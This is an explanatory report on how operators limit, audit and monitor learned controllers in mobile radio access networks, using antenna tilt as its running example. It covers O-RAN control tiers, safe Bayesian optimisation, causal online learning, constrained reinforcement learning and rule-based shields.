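# Assurance and auditing of AI controllers in mobile radio networks

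## What do learned controllers do in a radio network, and why do they need limits?

A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones and other devices to the operator's core network. It consists of base stations and the software that runs them. That software has many settings, such as an antenna's angle, its transmit power and the share of capacity that each service receives. A controller is software that reads measurements from the network and changes these settings in response. Some controllers follow rules that engineers wrote. Others learned their behaviour from data, and nobody can tell in advance what they will do in every situation. Assurance means the methods that keep such a controller within limits the operator can accept, and the evidence that those methods work. Auditing is the part of assurance in which people examine a controller, usually before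 it is allowed to control a live network.

### Cells, capacity and antenna tilt

A base station is the radio equipment at one site, often a mast or a rooftop, with antennas facing in several directions. The area that one antenna serves is a cell. Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues (2020), in *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a simulated city network of 7 base stations and 21 cells, three to a site. A phone normally connects to the cell it receives most strongly. The quality of the connection then depends on how that signal compares with everything else the phone picks up:

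signal quality = power from the serving cell ÷ (power from all other cells + receiver noise)

The signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio is the strength of a user's wanted signal divided by the combined strength of interference and noise. Xu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Site-Specific Cell Shaping*, count a user as in outage when this ratio falls below a fixed threshold. Signals from neighbouring cells count as interference, so a change that strengthens one cell can weaken service in the next.

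Antenna tilt illustrates this well and will be the running example. Downtilt is the angle at which an antenna's beam points below the horizontal, and operators can change it remotely. More downtilt concentrates the signal near the mast. The cell shrinks and can serve more users at a given data rate, but people at its edge may be left in a coverage hole, a place that no cell reaches properly. Less downtilt enlarges the cell, and too little makes it overlap its neighbours, which raises interference. *Learning Optimal Antenna Tilt Control Policies* (Vannella, Proutiere and colleagues, 2022) notes that the overlap also causes unnecessary handovers, with phones switching back and forth between two cells.

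The best tilt angle varies from site to site because buildings, terrain and wall materials block or reflect the signal. Xu and colleagues note that identical antenna settings can perform quite differently at two sites. An operator also cannot test every combination of angles. If each of 21 antennas had 16 possible angles, the network would have 16²¹ configurations, or about 2 × 10²⁵. Tilt is also only one of several settings. The optimisation campaign that *A Foundation Model for Large-Scale Wireless Network Planning, Operation and Optimization* (2026) draws on also adjusted the antennas' compass direction, transmit power and beam patterns, each of which affects coverage differently.

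Inside a cell, the base station allocates radio capacity to users in physical resource blocks (PRBs). A PRB is the smallest unit it allocates, a narrow band of frequencies for a very short time. An operator can also set aside part of the network as a slice, which runs as a separate logical network with its own service targets. For example, a port might rent a slice for its cranes. The operator's promises to such a customer on delay, throughput or availability form a service-level agreement (SLA).

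Operators judge network performance by key performance indicators (KPIs), which they calculate from raw measurements. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives handover success rate and the remaining margin on a promised delay limit as examples. For antenna tilt, Vannella and colleagues measure bad coverage using signal readings from the edge of the cell, defined as those whose round-trip time to the base station is beyond the 95th percentile. The KPI is the proportion of these readings that fall below a set strength. A controller that received only the average signal strength of the whole cell could miss poor coverage at the edge.

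### Three speeds of control

Some decisions in a radio network must be made within milliseconds, while others can wait for minutes. The O-RAN Alliance, which five large operators founded in 2018, has specified an architecture that sorts control by speed and supports software from independent suppliers. Its central element is the RAN intelligent controller (RIC), a platform that hosts control applications. The *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), in the edition published by the European standards body ETSI, assigns timescales to the two versions of the RIC as follows.

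| Time per decision | Where the decision happens | Software | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 milliseconds | The base station itself | The supplier's scheduler | Which user gets which PRBs |
| 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Near-real-time RIC | xApps | Which cell a moving phone should join |
| Above 1 second | Non-real-time RIC | rApps | How far to tilt an antenna |

The base station makes the fastest decisions itself because a round trip to an outside controller can take longer than the scheduler has to decide. Researchers have proposed applications that would run inside the base station and act at this speed, but Lu and colleagues report that the O-RAN specifications do not yet include them as a regular tier of control.

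Three interfaces matter most for supervision:

- E2 carries measurements from base stations to the near-real-time RIC, and control commands back.
- A1 carries policies from the non-real-time RIC to the near-real-time RIC, along with supporting information and models.
- O1 connects the operator's management system to the network for configuration, fault reports and performance data.

In *Intelligence as a Founding Principle*, Chih-Lin I, Xu and colleagues (2026) use load balancing to illustrate the division of labour. An rApp analyses trends across many cells and sets a policy for spreading users among them. An xApp then applies that policy to fresh measurements when it picks a new cell for a phone. Because both loops run at once, ETSI adds the condition that when two loops serve the same purpose, the slower one must be significantly slower than the faster one for the solution to be stable.

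The specification also requires the base station to keep serving users if the near-real-time RIC fails, though possibly without some of the optimisation. A1 policies are temporary and lapse when that RIC restarts. Neither provision protects against a RIC that works normally but sends a bad setting.

Much network automation runs outside this architecture. Before O-RAN, the mobile standards provided for self-organising networks, in which base stations tune themselves. In the distributed form, the operator sets performance targets, and the algorithm for meeting them typically runs inside the equipment supplier's own software. Chih-Lin I and colleagues observe that a target gives the operator limited control over how the base station meets it. An auditor also has little to examine beyond the target and the resulting KPIs.

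Assurance methods that depend on open interfaces will not reach every network. The five largest suppliers took 96 percent of the RAN market in the first three quarters of 2025, according to figures from the research firm Dell'Oro in the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell'Oro* (2025). The firm expects networks that mix suppliers to make up less than 5 percent of the market by 2030, as RCR Wireless News' *Dell'Oro raises O-RAN outlook on 5G, 6G demand* (2026) reports. Neither figure measures the use of RICs, since an operator with a single supplier can still run one.

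### How a controller learns

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. The tilt controller of Vannella and colleagues shows its four basic terms:

- The state is what the controller observes. Here it consists of the current downtilt of a cell and three KPIs, for coverage, capacity and signal quality, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
- An action is a change the controller can make. It can raise the downtilt by a fixed step, lower it by the same step, or leave it alone.
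- The reward is a number that scores the result. In this case it is log(1 + coverage² + capacity² + quality²).
- The policy is the rule that turns a state into a choice of action, often by giving each action a probability.

Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of the total reward r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

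To learn which actions work well, the controller has to try some whose effects are uncertain. This is called exploration, and it competes with exploitation, which means taking the action that looks best on present knowledge. Vannella and colleagues regarded exploration as the main source of danger in reinforcement learning, and wrote in 2020 that the risk of degraded service had kept reinforcement-learning tilt controllers in simulators. The 2022 paper cites a use of reinforcement learning in real networks, but still limits unrestricted exploration to test networks whose operators allow it. For production networks, it relies on records of an existing controller's past actions.

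Other controllers are built on language models. In the system of Xu and colleagues, one agent uses a description of the site and the history of earlier attempts to propose tilts and beam widths for all the antennas. A simulator traces the radio paths through a model of the city and calculates how many users would lose service. Another agent uses the results to diagnose what went wrong and writes advice for the next round. The whole process runs in simulation, and the first agent may choose only from antenna patterns that the designers have already validated.

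That library is itself a sensible limit. Belter and Głąbowski (2026) explain why such agents need limits in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, a review of the field. The agents' behaviour depends on the plans they generate, how they interpret their context and the external tools they call, which makes it hard to guarantee that their decisions will stay within bounds.

### Why a good average is not enough

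A reinforcement-learning controller can do exactly what it was trained to do and still cut people off. Take the reward formula above, with invented numbers. A cell starts with coverage 0.9, capacity 0.5 and quality 0.7, so the reward, the sum of their squares, is 1.55. The controller tilts the antenna down. Coverage drops to 0.6, capacity rises to 0.9 and quality stays the same, which raises the reward to 1.66 even though coverage has fallen by a third. A heavier weight on coverage would reverse this result, but it would only move the point at which gains elsewhere outweigh the loss. Lu and colleagues note more generally that shaping the reward does not guarantee that a network meets its operational requirements. Designers who take those requirements seriously state them as separate constraints.

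Averages over time have a similar weakness. Suppose the tilt controller tries a steeper angle one evening, gets poor results and never uses it again. The effect on the yearly average is negligible, and the controller may have learned something useful. But people at the edge of the cell lost their connection that evening, and one of them may have needed an ambulance. Emergency calls use the same cells as other traffic. In many countries a phone can use a rival operator's network for an emergency call, but only where that network has coverage.

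Conditions also change after training, so an earlier test score may not reflect how a controller performs now. Traffic changes with the seasons and new housing, users switch services, and engineers add or remove equipment. Belter and Głąbowski warn that a model may excel in the conditions it was trained and validated in but become unreliable when the environment shifts, as it does continuously in telecommunications.

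Controllers can also interfere with one another. The same tilt policy runs independently in every cell, yet each cell's performance depends on the tilt of its neighbours. Unrelated applications can interfere too. *Challenges for conflict mitigation in O-RAN's RAN Intelligent Controllers* (Adamczyk, 2023) gives the example of one xApp that tunes radio resources for a particular service while another is meant to cut power consumption, with neither inherently informed of the other's decisions. Such interference is called a conflict, and it can arise between controllers that each passed every test when run alone.

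A learned controller is not necessarily worse than the fixed rules it replaces, since rules also go out of date. Limits have drawbacks too. Vannella and colleagues criticised an earlier safety method, which kept the controller close to the behaviour of a trusted one, because it could be excessively conservative if its threshold was badly set. A controller that may never depart from current practice cannot improve on it, so users in an existing coverage hole continue to get poor service.

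### The four tasks of assurance

The first limits on a controller apply to exploration, while it is still learning. The operator, or a program acting for it, decides which settings the controller may try and how large a step it may take. For antenna tilt, this might mean a range of permitted angles and a rule against changing two neighbouring cells at once. Nobody yet knows the effect of an untried setting, so any limit has to rest on some assumption about how the network behaves between the settings already tried.

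Before deployment, when a controller has no authority over the live network, engineers can audit it by running it on recorded data, in a simulator or in a laboratory network to see what it would do. Adamczyk recommends testing each new application together with those already in the network. The operator can then reject the new application, reconfigure the others, or knowingly accept the drawbacks. The audit's reliability depends on how closely the test resembles the live network.

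That resemblance weakens over time, so someone has to keep observing the controller in operation. Belter and Głąbowski distinguish assurance at design time, which builds on assumptions made before deployment, from assurance at runtime, which checks whether those assumptions still hold. For the tilt controller, this means recording each change of angle and what happened at the cell edge afterwards, and stopping the controller if the results fall outside the agreed limits. Observation is limited because measurements reach a RIC late and in aggregated form, and because some controllers, as Adamczyk notes, were never designed to report how they reach their decisions.

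Arbitrating between goals is a different sort of task because measurement can't settle which goal should come first. Suppose an energy-saving controller is about to switch off a cell at night, but a tilt controller has narrowed the neighbouring cell's coverage because the first cell was covering the road between them. Both controllers may have explored within their limits, passed their audits and kept their own KPIs within target. Somebody still has to decide whether saving electricity or covering the road takes priority, and the network needs a component that applies that decision before the cell is switched off.

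## How can a controller try new settings on a live network without harming users?

A single trial of a new tilt angle on a live network can take a day, because operators often judge the result by daily totals of network counters. A bad angle affects users at the edge of the cell until the trial ends. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues at the equipment supplier Ericsson, 2020) describes this risk, and Vannella and colleagues avoided it by training on a trusted controller's logs. But those logs contain only the settings that the trusted controller used, which may not include the best angle.

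Safe Bayesian optimisation tries a setting on the live network only if earlier measurements indicate that it is acceptable. The search starts from a setting that engineers know works and moves outwards as results come in.

### Choosing the next trial

Bayesian optimisation is a way to find a good setting in few trials when each trial is slow or expensive. After every trial it updates a statistical model of the network, usually a Gaussian process, and uses the model to choose the next trial. For every possible setting, a Gaussian process gives a mean, which is the best estimate of the KPI at that setting, and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. The model assumes that similar settings have similar effects, so the standard deviation is small near settings the operator has already tried and grows with distance from them.

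Plain Bayesian optimisation will try a harmful setting if the result would be informative. In 2015 Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt, an algorithm that rules out such settings beforehand. It defined a setting as safe if the quantity being maximised stayed above a minimum level. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended it to SafeOpt-MC, which accepts several safety limits on other quantities, and tested it on a small drone. The extension suits antenna tilt, where average throughput can rise while the cell edge loses coverage, because an operator can maximise throughput and set a separate minimum for coverage.

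One round of SafeOpt-MC works as follows:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to each KPI, using all the results so far.
2. For each setting and each safety limit, compute the lower confidence bound, which is mean − √β × standard deviation. The designers choose β, and a larger value is more cautious.
3. Allow a setting only if its bound reaches the threshold for every safety limit.
4. Among the allowed settings, find those that might turn out to be the best and those whose trial might widen the allowed set. Try the one with the most uncertain prediction.
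5. Measure the result, add it to the data and start again.

Suppose that β is 2, so that √β is about 1.41, and that coverage on a scale from 0 to 1 must be at least 0.4. Two untried tilts compare like this:

| Tilt | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower confidence bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.55 − 1.41 × 0.05 = 0.48 | Allowed |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 − 1.41 × 0.10 = 0.36 | Refused |

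Tilt B would probably have been fine. If the model is right, its chance of falling below 0.4 is about 16 percent, compared with roughly 0.1 percent for tilt A. The controller may also be able to accept B later. Trials at neighbouring angles reduce the uncertainty about B, and once its standard deviation drops to 0.07 with the mean unchanged, the bound is just above the threshold.

As an example of step 4, suppose three allowed tilts have predicted throughput ranges of 0.55 to 0.65, 0.48 to 0.68, and 0.39 to 0.51, again on a scale from 0 to 1. The third tilt can't be the best, because the top of its range is below the bottom of the first tilt's range. The algorithm gives priority to the second tilt, because its range is the widest and a trial there would provide the most information. It might still try the third tilt if a good result there would bring new settings into the allowed set.

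The method needs at least one safe setting to start from. Berkenkamp and colleagues also point out that it can find only the best setting it can reach safely from there. If tilts of 4 and 10 degrees both work well but 7 degrees leaves a coverage hole, a search that starts at 4 degrees may never get to 10.

### Borrowing data from similar antennas

A newly installed antenna has no history, so the search begins with a very small allowed set. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) of Ericsson Research addressed this by giving the new antenna data from a similar one. They describe their study as the first to apply safe Bayesian optimisation to mobile networks. Before trying any new tilt, their algorithm, CoSBO, compares how the new antenna and the older ones respond to changes in a different setting, the horizontal width of the beam. It picks the older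 antenna with the highest correlation and copies ten data points about tilt from that antenna into the new one's model. SafeOpt-MC then takes over the search.

The model gives points borrowed from another antenna less weight than the new antenna's own measurements. It labels each borrowed point with the correlation between the two antennas, and each of the new antenna's own measurements with a 1, the value for a perfect match. The borrowed points lose influence as the new antenna's measurements accumulate.

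Castell Blasco and Bouton tested the algorithm on 15 simulated networks, which they made by running five artificial city maps at three levels of traffic. Each map had 1,000 users and between seven and twelve base stations. They repeated every search from ten safe starting points, with 60 trials per search. When tuning tilt, the algorithm maximised average user throughput, subject to a safety limit on the number of users with an acceptable signal.

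With data from the best-matched antennas, CoSBO reached the best tilt about seven trials sooner than SafeOpt-MC, which would save an operator about a week at one trial a day. The gain for beamwidth was smaller. CoSBO was ahead on average early in the search, but the two algorithms' results largely overlapped. With data from the worst-matched antennas, whose average correlation with the new antenna was 0.15 for tilt and 0.39 for beamwidth, CoSBO performed about as well as SafeOpt-MC, so the poorly matched data did not slow the search.

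An operator also needs to know how often the search tried unsafe settings, which the study doesn't report. This omission matters most for the poorly matched antennas. In one run that the paper illustrates, data borrowed from another antenna opened up three separate safe regions, which let the search jump over settings that SafeOpt-MC could not have crossed. This helps if the two antennas are similar, but otherwise the model may allow an unsafe angle because it worked for the other antenna. Castell Blasco and Bouton suggest requiring a minimum correlation before borrowing data, but leave this for future work.

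The researchers scaled every KPI from 0 to 1 using its true lowest and highest values, which they knew only because they had simulated every setting. These values would be hard to obtain on a live network, so they propose estimating them from past performance counters. The safety limit also protects coverage only in the cell being tuned. Since a tilt change can harm users in neighbouring cells, an operator would want limits for those cells too. SafeOpt-MC can handle several limits, but the experiments used one.

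### Learning from records before intervening

Some networks have plenty of records but no list of settings that engineers would vouch for. In *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) present Causal Online Learning (COL), a method that starts from the records and looks for the safe region. This is the set of settings for which the network meets its specification with at least a stated probability. They developed COL for base stations whose software runs on shared cloud servers, where the settings include processing power and memory as well as radio parameters.

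In its first phase, COL only observes. Records can mislead, however. If engineers give a server more processing power whenever traffic rises, the data will show high processing power alongside slow service, and a naive model would conclude that processing power slows the network down. COL avoids this error with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. The graph shows what to hold constant in a comparison. For the effect of processor allocation on power consumption, Hammar and colleagues derive

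P(power | set allocation to c) = Σ P(power | allocation = c, previous allocation = c′) × P(previous allocation = c′)

where the sum runs over all previous allocations c′. Everything on the right-hand side comes from records, so the formula predicts the effect of a change that nobody has made yet. The graph for their test network has 220 variables and 367 links. They drew it from their knowledge of the network's configuration and then checked it with statistical tests, which found no conflict with the data. Such tests can expose a wrong graph, but passing them does not prove that the graph is complete.

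In the second phase, COL intervenes by changing a setting and observing the result. A Gaussian process now predicts the probability that each setting meets the specification. COL subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each prediction, keeps the settings that still reach the required probability, and tries the one expected to give the most information for its cost.

The first test was a toy simulation in which the specification required servers to respond within 50 milliseconds. Hammar and colleagues compared COL with two constrained reinforcement-learning methods, which learn to respect a limit during training. The table gives the number of unsafe interventions before each method converged, averaged over ten runs.

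| Method | Fixed safe region | Shrinking safe region |
|---|---|---|
| COL | 6 | 20 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 60,342 | 23,412 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63,272 | 64,293 |

The methods had different aims, so the large gap doesn't show that COL is thousands of times better at the same job. COL tried to map the safe region, whereas the other two tried to find a policy that used as little processing power and memory as possible. That goal could lead them to unsafe settings, because in the simulation with a fixed safe region, the response time is at least 175 milliseconds when both resources are at zero. The comparison does show why nobody should let an untrained reinforcement-learning controller explore on a live network.

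COL's own count of violations also looks worse relative to the number of trials. COL had an intervention budget of 20, and each intervention used at least 0.5 of it. If that budget applied throughout, COL made at most 40 interventions, so at least 15 percent of them broke the specification when the safe region was fixed, and about half did when it was shrinking.

The other test used a 5G testbed with four base stations running as software on two servers. Software connections replaced the radio links, so the results do not cover interference or signal fading. Hammar and colleagues collected 168 hours of measurements, then gave COL two tasks.

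In one task, COL had to find safe processor allocations, meaning those that kept throughput above 5 megabits per second and power below 95 watts. The causal information made little difference here. The records covered only allocations between 0.6 and 1.0 processor cores, while the permitted range was 0.3 to 3. COL needed several unsafe interventions to learn about the rest of that range.

In the other task, COL had to find how large a load difference between two cells should trigger moving a phone from one to the other. The records covered the entire range of this threshold. COL needed almost no unsafe interventions and was about ten times as efficient as a version without the causal information.

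This tenfold gain depended on having records from the whole range of thresholds, which existed because the researchers had varied the threshold across that range during those 168 hours. Doing so harms nobody in a testbed. A production network will have such records only if someone has already tried the extreme settings on real users, and most operators leave a working threshold alone. COL is therefore likely to help least on networks where few settings have been tried, which are the ones that most need exploration.

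### What a safety level of 0.8 allows

Two probabilities define COL's guarantee. The safety level is the minimum probability with which a setting must meet the specification. The confidence level is the probability that every setting in the estimated region reaches the safety level. On the testbed, Hammar and colleagues set the safety level to 0.8 and the confidence level to 0.7.

A setting with a safety level of 0.8 may break the specification one time in five and still count as safe. In the processor task, COL judged each setting over 20 measurement periods of 15 seconds, so a "safe" setting could fail in 20 percent of five-minute windows. If failures in different windows were independent, it would run for an hour without failing only about 7 percent of the time. The confidence level of 0.7 also allows a 30 percent chance that the region contains at least one setting that fails even more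 often.

Such levels are reasonable in a testbed, where a failure harms no one. A port that rents a slice to control its cranes would want much stricter levels, which are hard to verify. To show with 95 percent confidence that a setting fails less than once in 1,000 windows, an operator would need about 3,000 consecutive windows without a failure. At one window a day, that takes more than eight years. A Gaussian process needs far fewer trials because it uses results from one setting to predict how similar settings will behave. The safety claim is therefore only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

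Hammar and colleagues write that a confidence level of 1 would prevent all unsafe interventions but might slow learning. Their formula implies that COL could not approve any setting at that level, because the margin grows without limit as the confidence level approaches 1.

### The smoothness assumption

How far a Gaussian process can generalise from one setting to the next depends mainly on its lengthscale, the distance over which the designers expect a KPI to stay similar. After a single, nearly noise-free measurement, the standard deviation at a distance d is

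σ = s × √(1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²))

where ℓ is the lengthscale and s is the uncertainty before any measurement. Castell Blasco and Bouton used s² = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, and repeated their experiments with ℓ = 4. To see the effect, suppose that the unit is one degree, that coverage at the current tilt is 0.48 and that the threshold is 0.4. For a tilt 0.1 degrees away, the lower confidence bound is 0.38 with ℓ = 1 and 0.45 with ℓ = 4. The algorithm refuses the change in one case and allows it in the other, on the same evidence.

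Castell Blasco and Bouton found that the longer lengthscale suited tilt, whose effects are smooth, but did slightly worse for beamwidth, whose effects vary a lot. They acknowledge that the longer lengthscale also raises the risk of selecting unsafe settings. An engineer who doesn't yet know how a KPI responds can't be sure of picking the right lengthscale in advance.

The formal guarantee also needs a "smoothness bound", an upper limit on how strongly the true KPI curve can vary, as measured by the curve's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) explains that SafeOpt keeps every trial safe with the chosen probability if the bound is correct and the designers calculate β from it, but that there is no formal guarantee if they merely guess the bound.

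Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations replaced the calculated multiplier with a constant, usually 2, and so lost the guarantee. In their numerical experiments, such shortcuts could lead to significant violations of the bounds even in fairly benign conditions. Castell Blasco and Bouton also use a constant, chosen to balance exploration against performance. They set β to 2, but the method uses its square root, so they subtract only 1.41 standard deviations. Their paper describes the method as maintaining formal safety guarantees, but by Fiedler and colleagues' argument it does not.

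It is easy to see why designers prefer a constant. COL's proof uses the formula

β = 2B² + 300 γ ln³(t / (1 − α))

where B is the smoothness bound, γ measures how much the data can reveal, t counts the trials and α is the confidence level. With γ = 1, α = 0.8 and a single trial, √β is more than 35. Few settings would survive a margin of 35 standard deviations. Fiedler and colleagues favour a newer formula whose margins, in their experiments, were only slightly wider than the usual constants. It still requires the smoothness bound, and they argue that engineers cannot at present derive one from the knowledge they typically have. COL depends on the same bound, so a correct causal graph is not enough to make it safe.

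Choosing a very high bound does not solve the problem either. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), a longer paper from the same group, a bound that is too low easily leads to safety violations, while one that is too high can leave the algorithm with no settings it is allowed to try.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the smoothness bound from data and proves that its algorithm is safe with high probability. The estimate has to err on the high side, because a curve fitted through a few points tends to be smoother than the real one. The 2023 paper on conformal prediction makes no assumption about smoothness. Its method adjusts the safety margin based on the results of earlier trials, but allows a small, controlled rate of violations.

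Fiedler and colleagues propose a limit that engineers can interpret more easily, the maximum rate at which a KPI can change. Suppose measured coverage at 6 degrees is 0.60, the measurement is off by at most 0.02, and coverage changes by at most 0.08 per degree. Coverage at 8 degrees must then be at least 0.60 − 0.02 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.42, which is above a threshold of 0.4. At 9 degrees it could be as low as 0.34, so the algorithm would not try that setting yet. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to find promising settings, but no longer to determine which ones are safe. An engineer might take the maximum rate from physics or from a detailed simulation. If the KPI changes faster than that at a real site, this guarantee fails as well.

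### When the network changes during the search

All these calculations rely on old measurements as evidence about the present. A search of 60 daily trials lasts two months, long enough for traffic or the surroundings to change. Hammar and colleagues state that the model converges to the true probabilities only while the network's behaviour stays the same. In their toy simulation, a steadily growing load shrank the safe region and more than tripled the number of unsafe interventions.

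*inRAN* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026) studied changing conditions over a real radio link in a laboratory. A single modem used a slice to send images to a server, which identified the objects in them. In each round, the controller chose how many PRBs the slice received. It had to use as few as possible while ensuring that at least 70 percent of the answers arrived within 500 milliseconds. inRAN aimed for 80 percent to leave a margin. Its model consisted of ten small neural networks, which it retrained after every round, and it used their disagreement to measure uncertainty.

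inRAN met the requirement in 92.67 percent of 300 rounds. A Gaussian-process method that handled violations only through a penalty met it in 55.67 percent, and a fixed table of measurements made beforehand met it in 77.33 percent. No method met the requirement in every round, and Zhao and colleagues consider doing so often impractical when conditions change unpredictably.

inRAN also needed about ten rounds on average to adjust to new conditions. In a longer experiment, each round took about 25 seconds of computing, mostly for retraining. The near-real-time RIC that hosted the controller should complete its loop within a second. The researchers expect graphics processors to reduce the computing time to seconds. Until the model has caught up, a controller of this type chooses settings based on outdated network conditions.

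### Fixed limits on each trial

Operators can also restrict trials with numerical limits, which need no statistical model. Mobile standards have included such limits for some time, for instance for the function that automatically tunes handovers. *38.300 v19.3.0*, the current text from the mobile standards body 3GPP, requires this function to keep all automatic changes within ranges that the operator's management system allows.

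ETSI's *TS 128 313 V17.9.0* (2024) lists the values that the operator can set. One is how far the handover trigger, the difference in signal strength at which a phone moves to another cell, may deviate from its default. The operator can allow up to 10 decibels in either direction, in steps of half a decibel. Another is the dwell time, the minimum time between changes to the trigger, which can be set from zero to 604,800 seconds (one week). 3GPP explains that this wait keeps the algorithm stable and helps it converge. The wait also helps when testing new settings, because a controller that waits long enough can measure the full effect of one change before making the next.

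These are ranges of legal values, and the standards leave the choice to the operator. A dwell time of zero imposes no wait, and a deviation of 10 decibels means the stronger signal has ten times the power of the weaker one. The permitted range also does not limit the size of a single step. A controller that may tilt an antenna anywhere between 2 and 12 degrees could go from one end to the other in one move unless a separate rule limits it to, say, half a degree at a time. The "trust region" in inRAN restricts only the steps inside the calculation, so the setting that finally reaches the network can still be far from the previous one.

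For coverage and capacity problems, ETSI describes a cycle in which the controller adjusts settings within specified ranges, checks whether the problem is gone, and may restore the old settings if it is not. The check and the restoration are both optional, but an operator that allows live exploration has good reason to require both, because a bad trial harms users for as long as it lasts.

The timing of a trial can also matter. At night fewer people would notice a bad setting, but the result may not hold at rush hour. Castell Blasco and Bouton treated the same city map at low, medium and high traffic as three different problems, because load changes the performance and safety of a setting. A tilt that passes at 3 a.m. therefore needs another careful trial in the daytime, preferably starting with a smaller step.

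The number of cells in a trial affects how many people a mistake can reach and how much the operator can learn. If two neighbouring antennas change tilt on the same day and coverage between them gets worse, the daily figures do not show which change caused it, and the model's estimates for both may be wrong. CoSBO tunes one antenna at a time. At that rate, running 60 daily trials for each cell in a 21-cell network would take almost three and a half years. An operator would therefore have to run trials in parallel, in cells far enough apart not to affect each other.

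## How are unsafe actions stopped once a controller is running?

Limits on exploration apply to planned trials, but a controller running a live network also makes routine decisions, sometimes several a second, and no engineer reviews each one before it takes effect. Engineers can guard against bad decisions by training the controller to avoid violations, by automatically checking every action before it reaches the base station, or by monitoring the results and switching to a simpler controller when they get worse.

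### A budget for violations

Constrained reinforcement learning gives a controller a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 for every second in which a slice breaks its SLA, and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ ζ

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, ζ is the budget, and E is the average over all the ways that traffic and the controller's own choices might turn out. Designers usually turn the condition into a "Lagrangian" penalty and maximise

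E[total reward] − λ × (E[total cost] − ζ)

Here λ acts as a price on violations. The training program adjusts it after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − ζ))

With a step size η of 0.001, a round that exceeds the budget by 20 raises the penalty weight λ by 0.02. λ keeps rising until violations no longer increase the controller's net reward, so the designers don't have to guess the right weight in advance.

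*SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO* (Kumar, 2026) tested this method on energy saving in seven simulated cells. Every second, the controller set each cell to active, light sleep or deep sleep. A cell in deep sleep used 30 percent of the energy of an active cell and kept 35 percent of its own capacity. Delay or lost throughput above a fixed limit counted as a violation.

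| Controller | Energy use, normal traffic | Violations, normal traffic | Violations, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells always on | 0.857 | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed load thresholds | 0.369 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning without constraints | 0.291 | 83.8% | 99.9% |
| Training on normal traffic only | 0.371 | 0.04% | 47.4% |
| Constraints and training on both kinds of traffic | 0.502 | 0.7% | 0% |

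The constraints worked, since the controller broke the SLA most of the time without them. But the fixed thresholds protected users at least as well and used about a quarter less energy in normal traffic. The constrained controller changed sleep modes less often and used about 1 percent less energy in heavy traffic, but these advantages are too small to justify replacing the thresholds.

Once training ends, nothing in Kumar's design checks an action against the service-level agreement (SLA) before carrying it out. The controllers did not learn during the evaluation, and λ affects only training. A controller trained only on normal traffic failed almost half the time when traffic grew heavy.

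### Why a limit on the average permits violations

A budget of 1 percent allows 864 bad seconds a day, which could all be consecutive. A port that controls its cranes over the slice would then lose control of them for more than 14 minutes. Because the formula also averages over possible days, 99 perfect days and one day of complete outage would meet the same budget.

A controller can also meet a limit on average delay while delay is sometimes far above it. If delay is 5 milliseconds in nine periods and 55 in the tenth, the average is 10, which meets a 10-millisecond limit. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that constrained methods typically satisfy their limits only in expectation, and most reliably near the end of training. Recent designs still rely on averages. *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Sleep Control in Mobile Networks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) sets limits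 on time-averaged packet loss and throughput.

Designers can instead penalise the average of the worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. In the delay example, the average over the worst tenth of periods is 55 milliseconds, so the good periods no longer obscure the bad one. Lu and colleagues also describe a risk-aware rApp for coverage, by Kasi and co-workers, that operators can make more or less cautious depending on how much they trust its underlying model. Such methods make severe failures rarer, but they don't block any particular action.

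### Shields: checking each action against a rule

A shield sits between the controller and the network and blocks or replaces actions that would break a stated rule. An early shield for antenna tilt, by Aumayr and colleagues, compared the learned controller's performance with that of safe baselines. Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Safe RAN control*, wanted operators to be able to state which network conditions are unacceptable, whatever the reward. Their method, which they developed mainly at Ericsson, works as follows:

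1. An engineer writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". An example is "always (coverage is high)".
2. Software translates the rule into an automaton, a diagram that tracks whether a sequence of events satisfies the rule.
3. The software builds an abstract model of the network from simulated training data. It keeps only the KPIs that the rule mentions, sorts their values into a few bins, and estimates how likely each action is to move the network from one bin to another.
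4. A model checker combines the abstract model with an automaton for the opposite of the rule. Every path it finds through this combination is a way to break the rule.
5. When the controller proposes a tilt change, the shield blocks it if the probability of entering such a path is 10 percent.

Nikou and colleagues tested the shield in a simulated city network with 21 cells and 2,000 users. For a rule on signal quality and coverage, the share of safe states rose from 76 to 81.6 percent. They also report that the number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. The reward rose by more than two thirds in the first test, probably because the reward also depends on coverage and quality, so blocking bad actions raised it too.

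Hundreds of unsafe states remained even with the shield on. The 10 percent threshold allows any action with a lower risk than that, according to the model. Nikou and colleagues note that an operator could make the shield stricter, up to blocking every action with any chance of a violation. That might leave a controller with very few actions.

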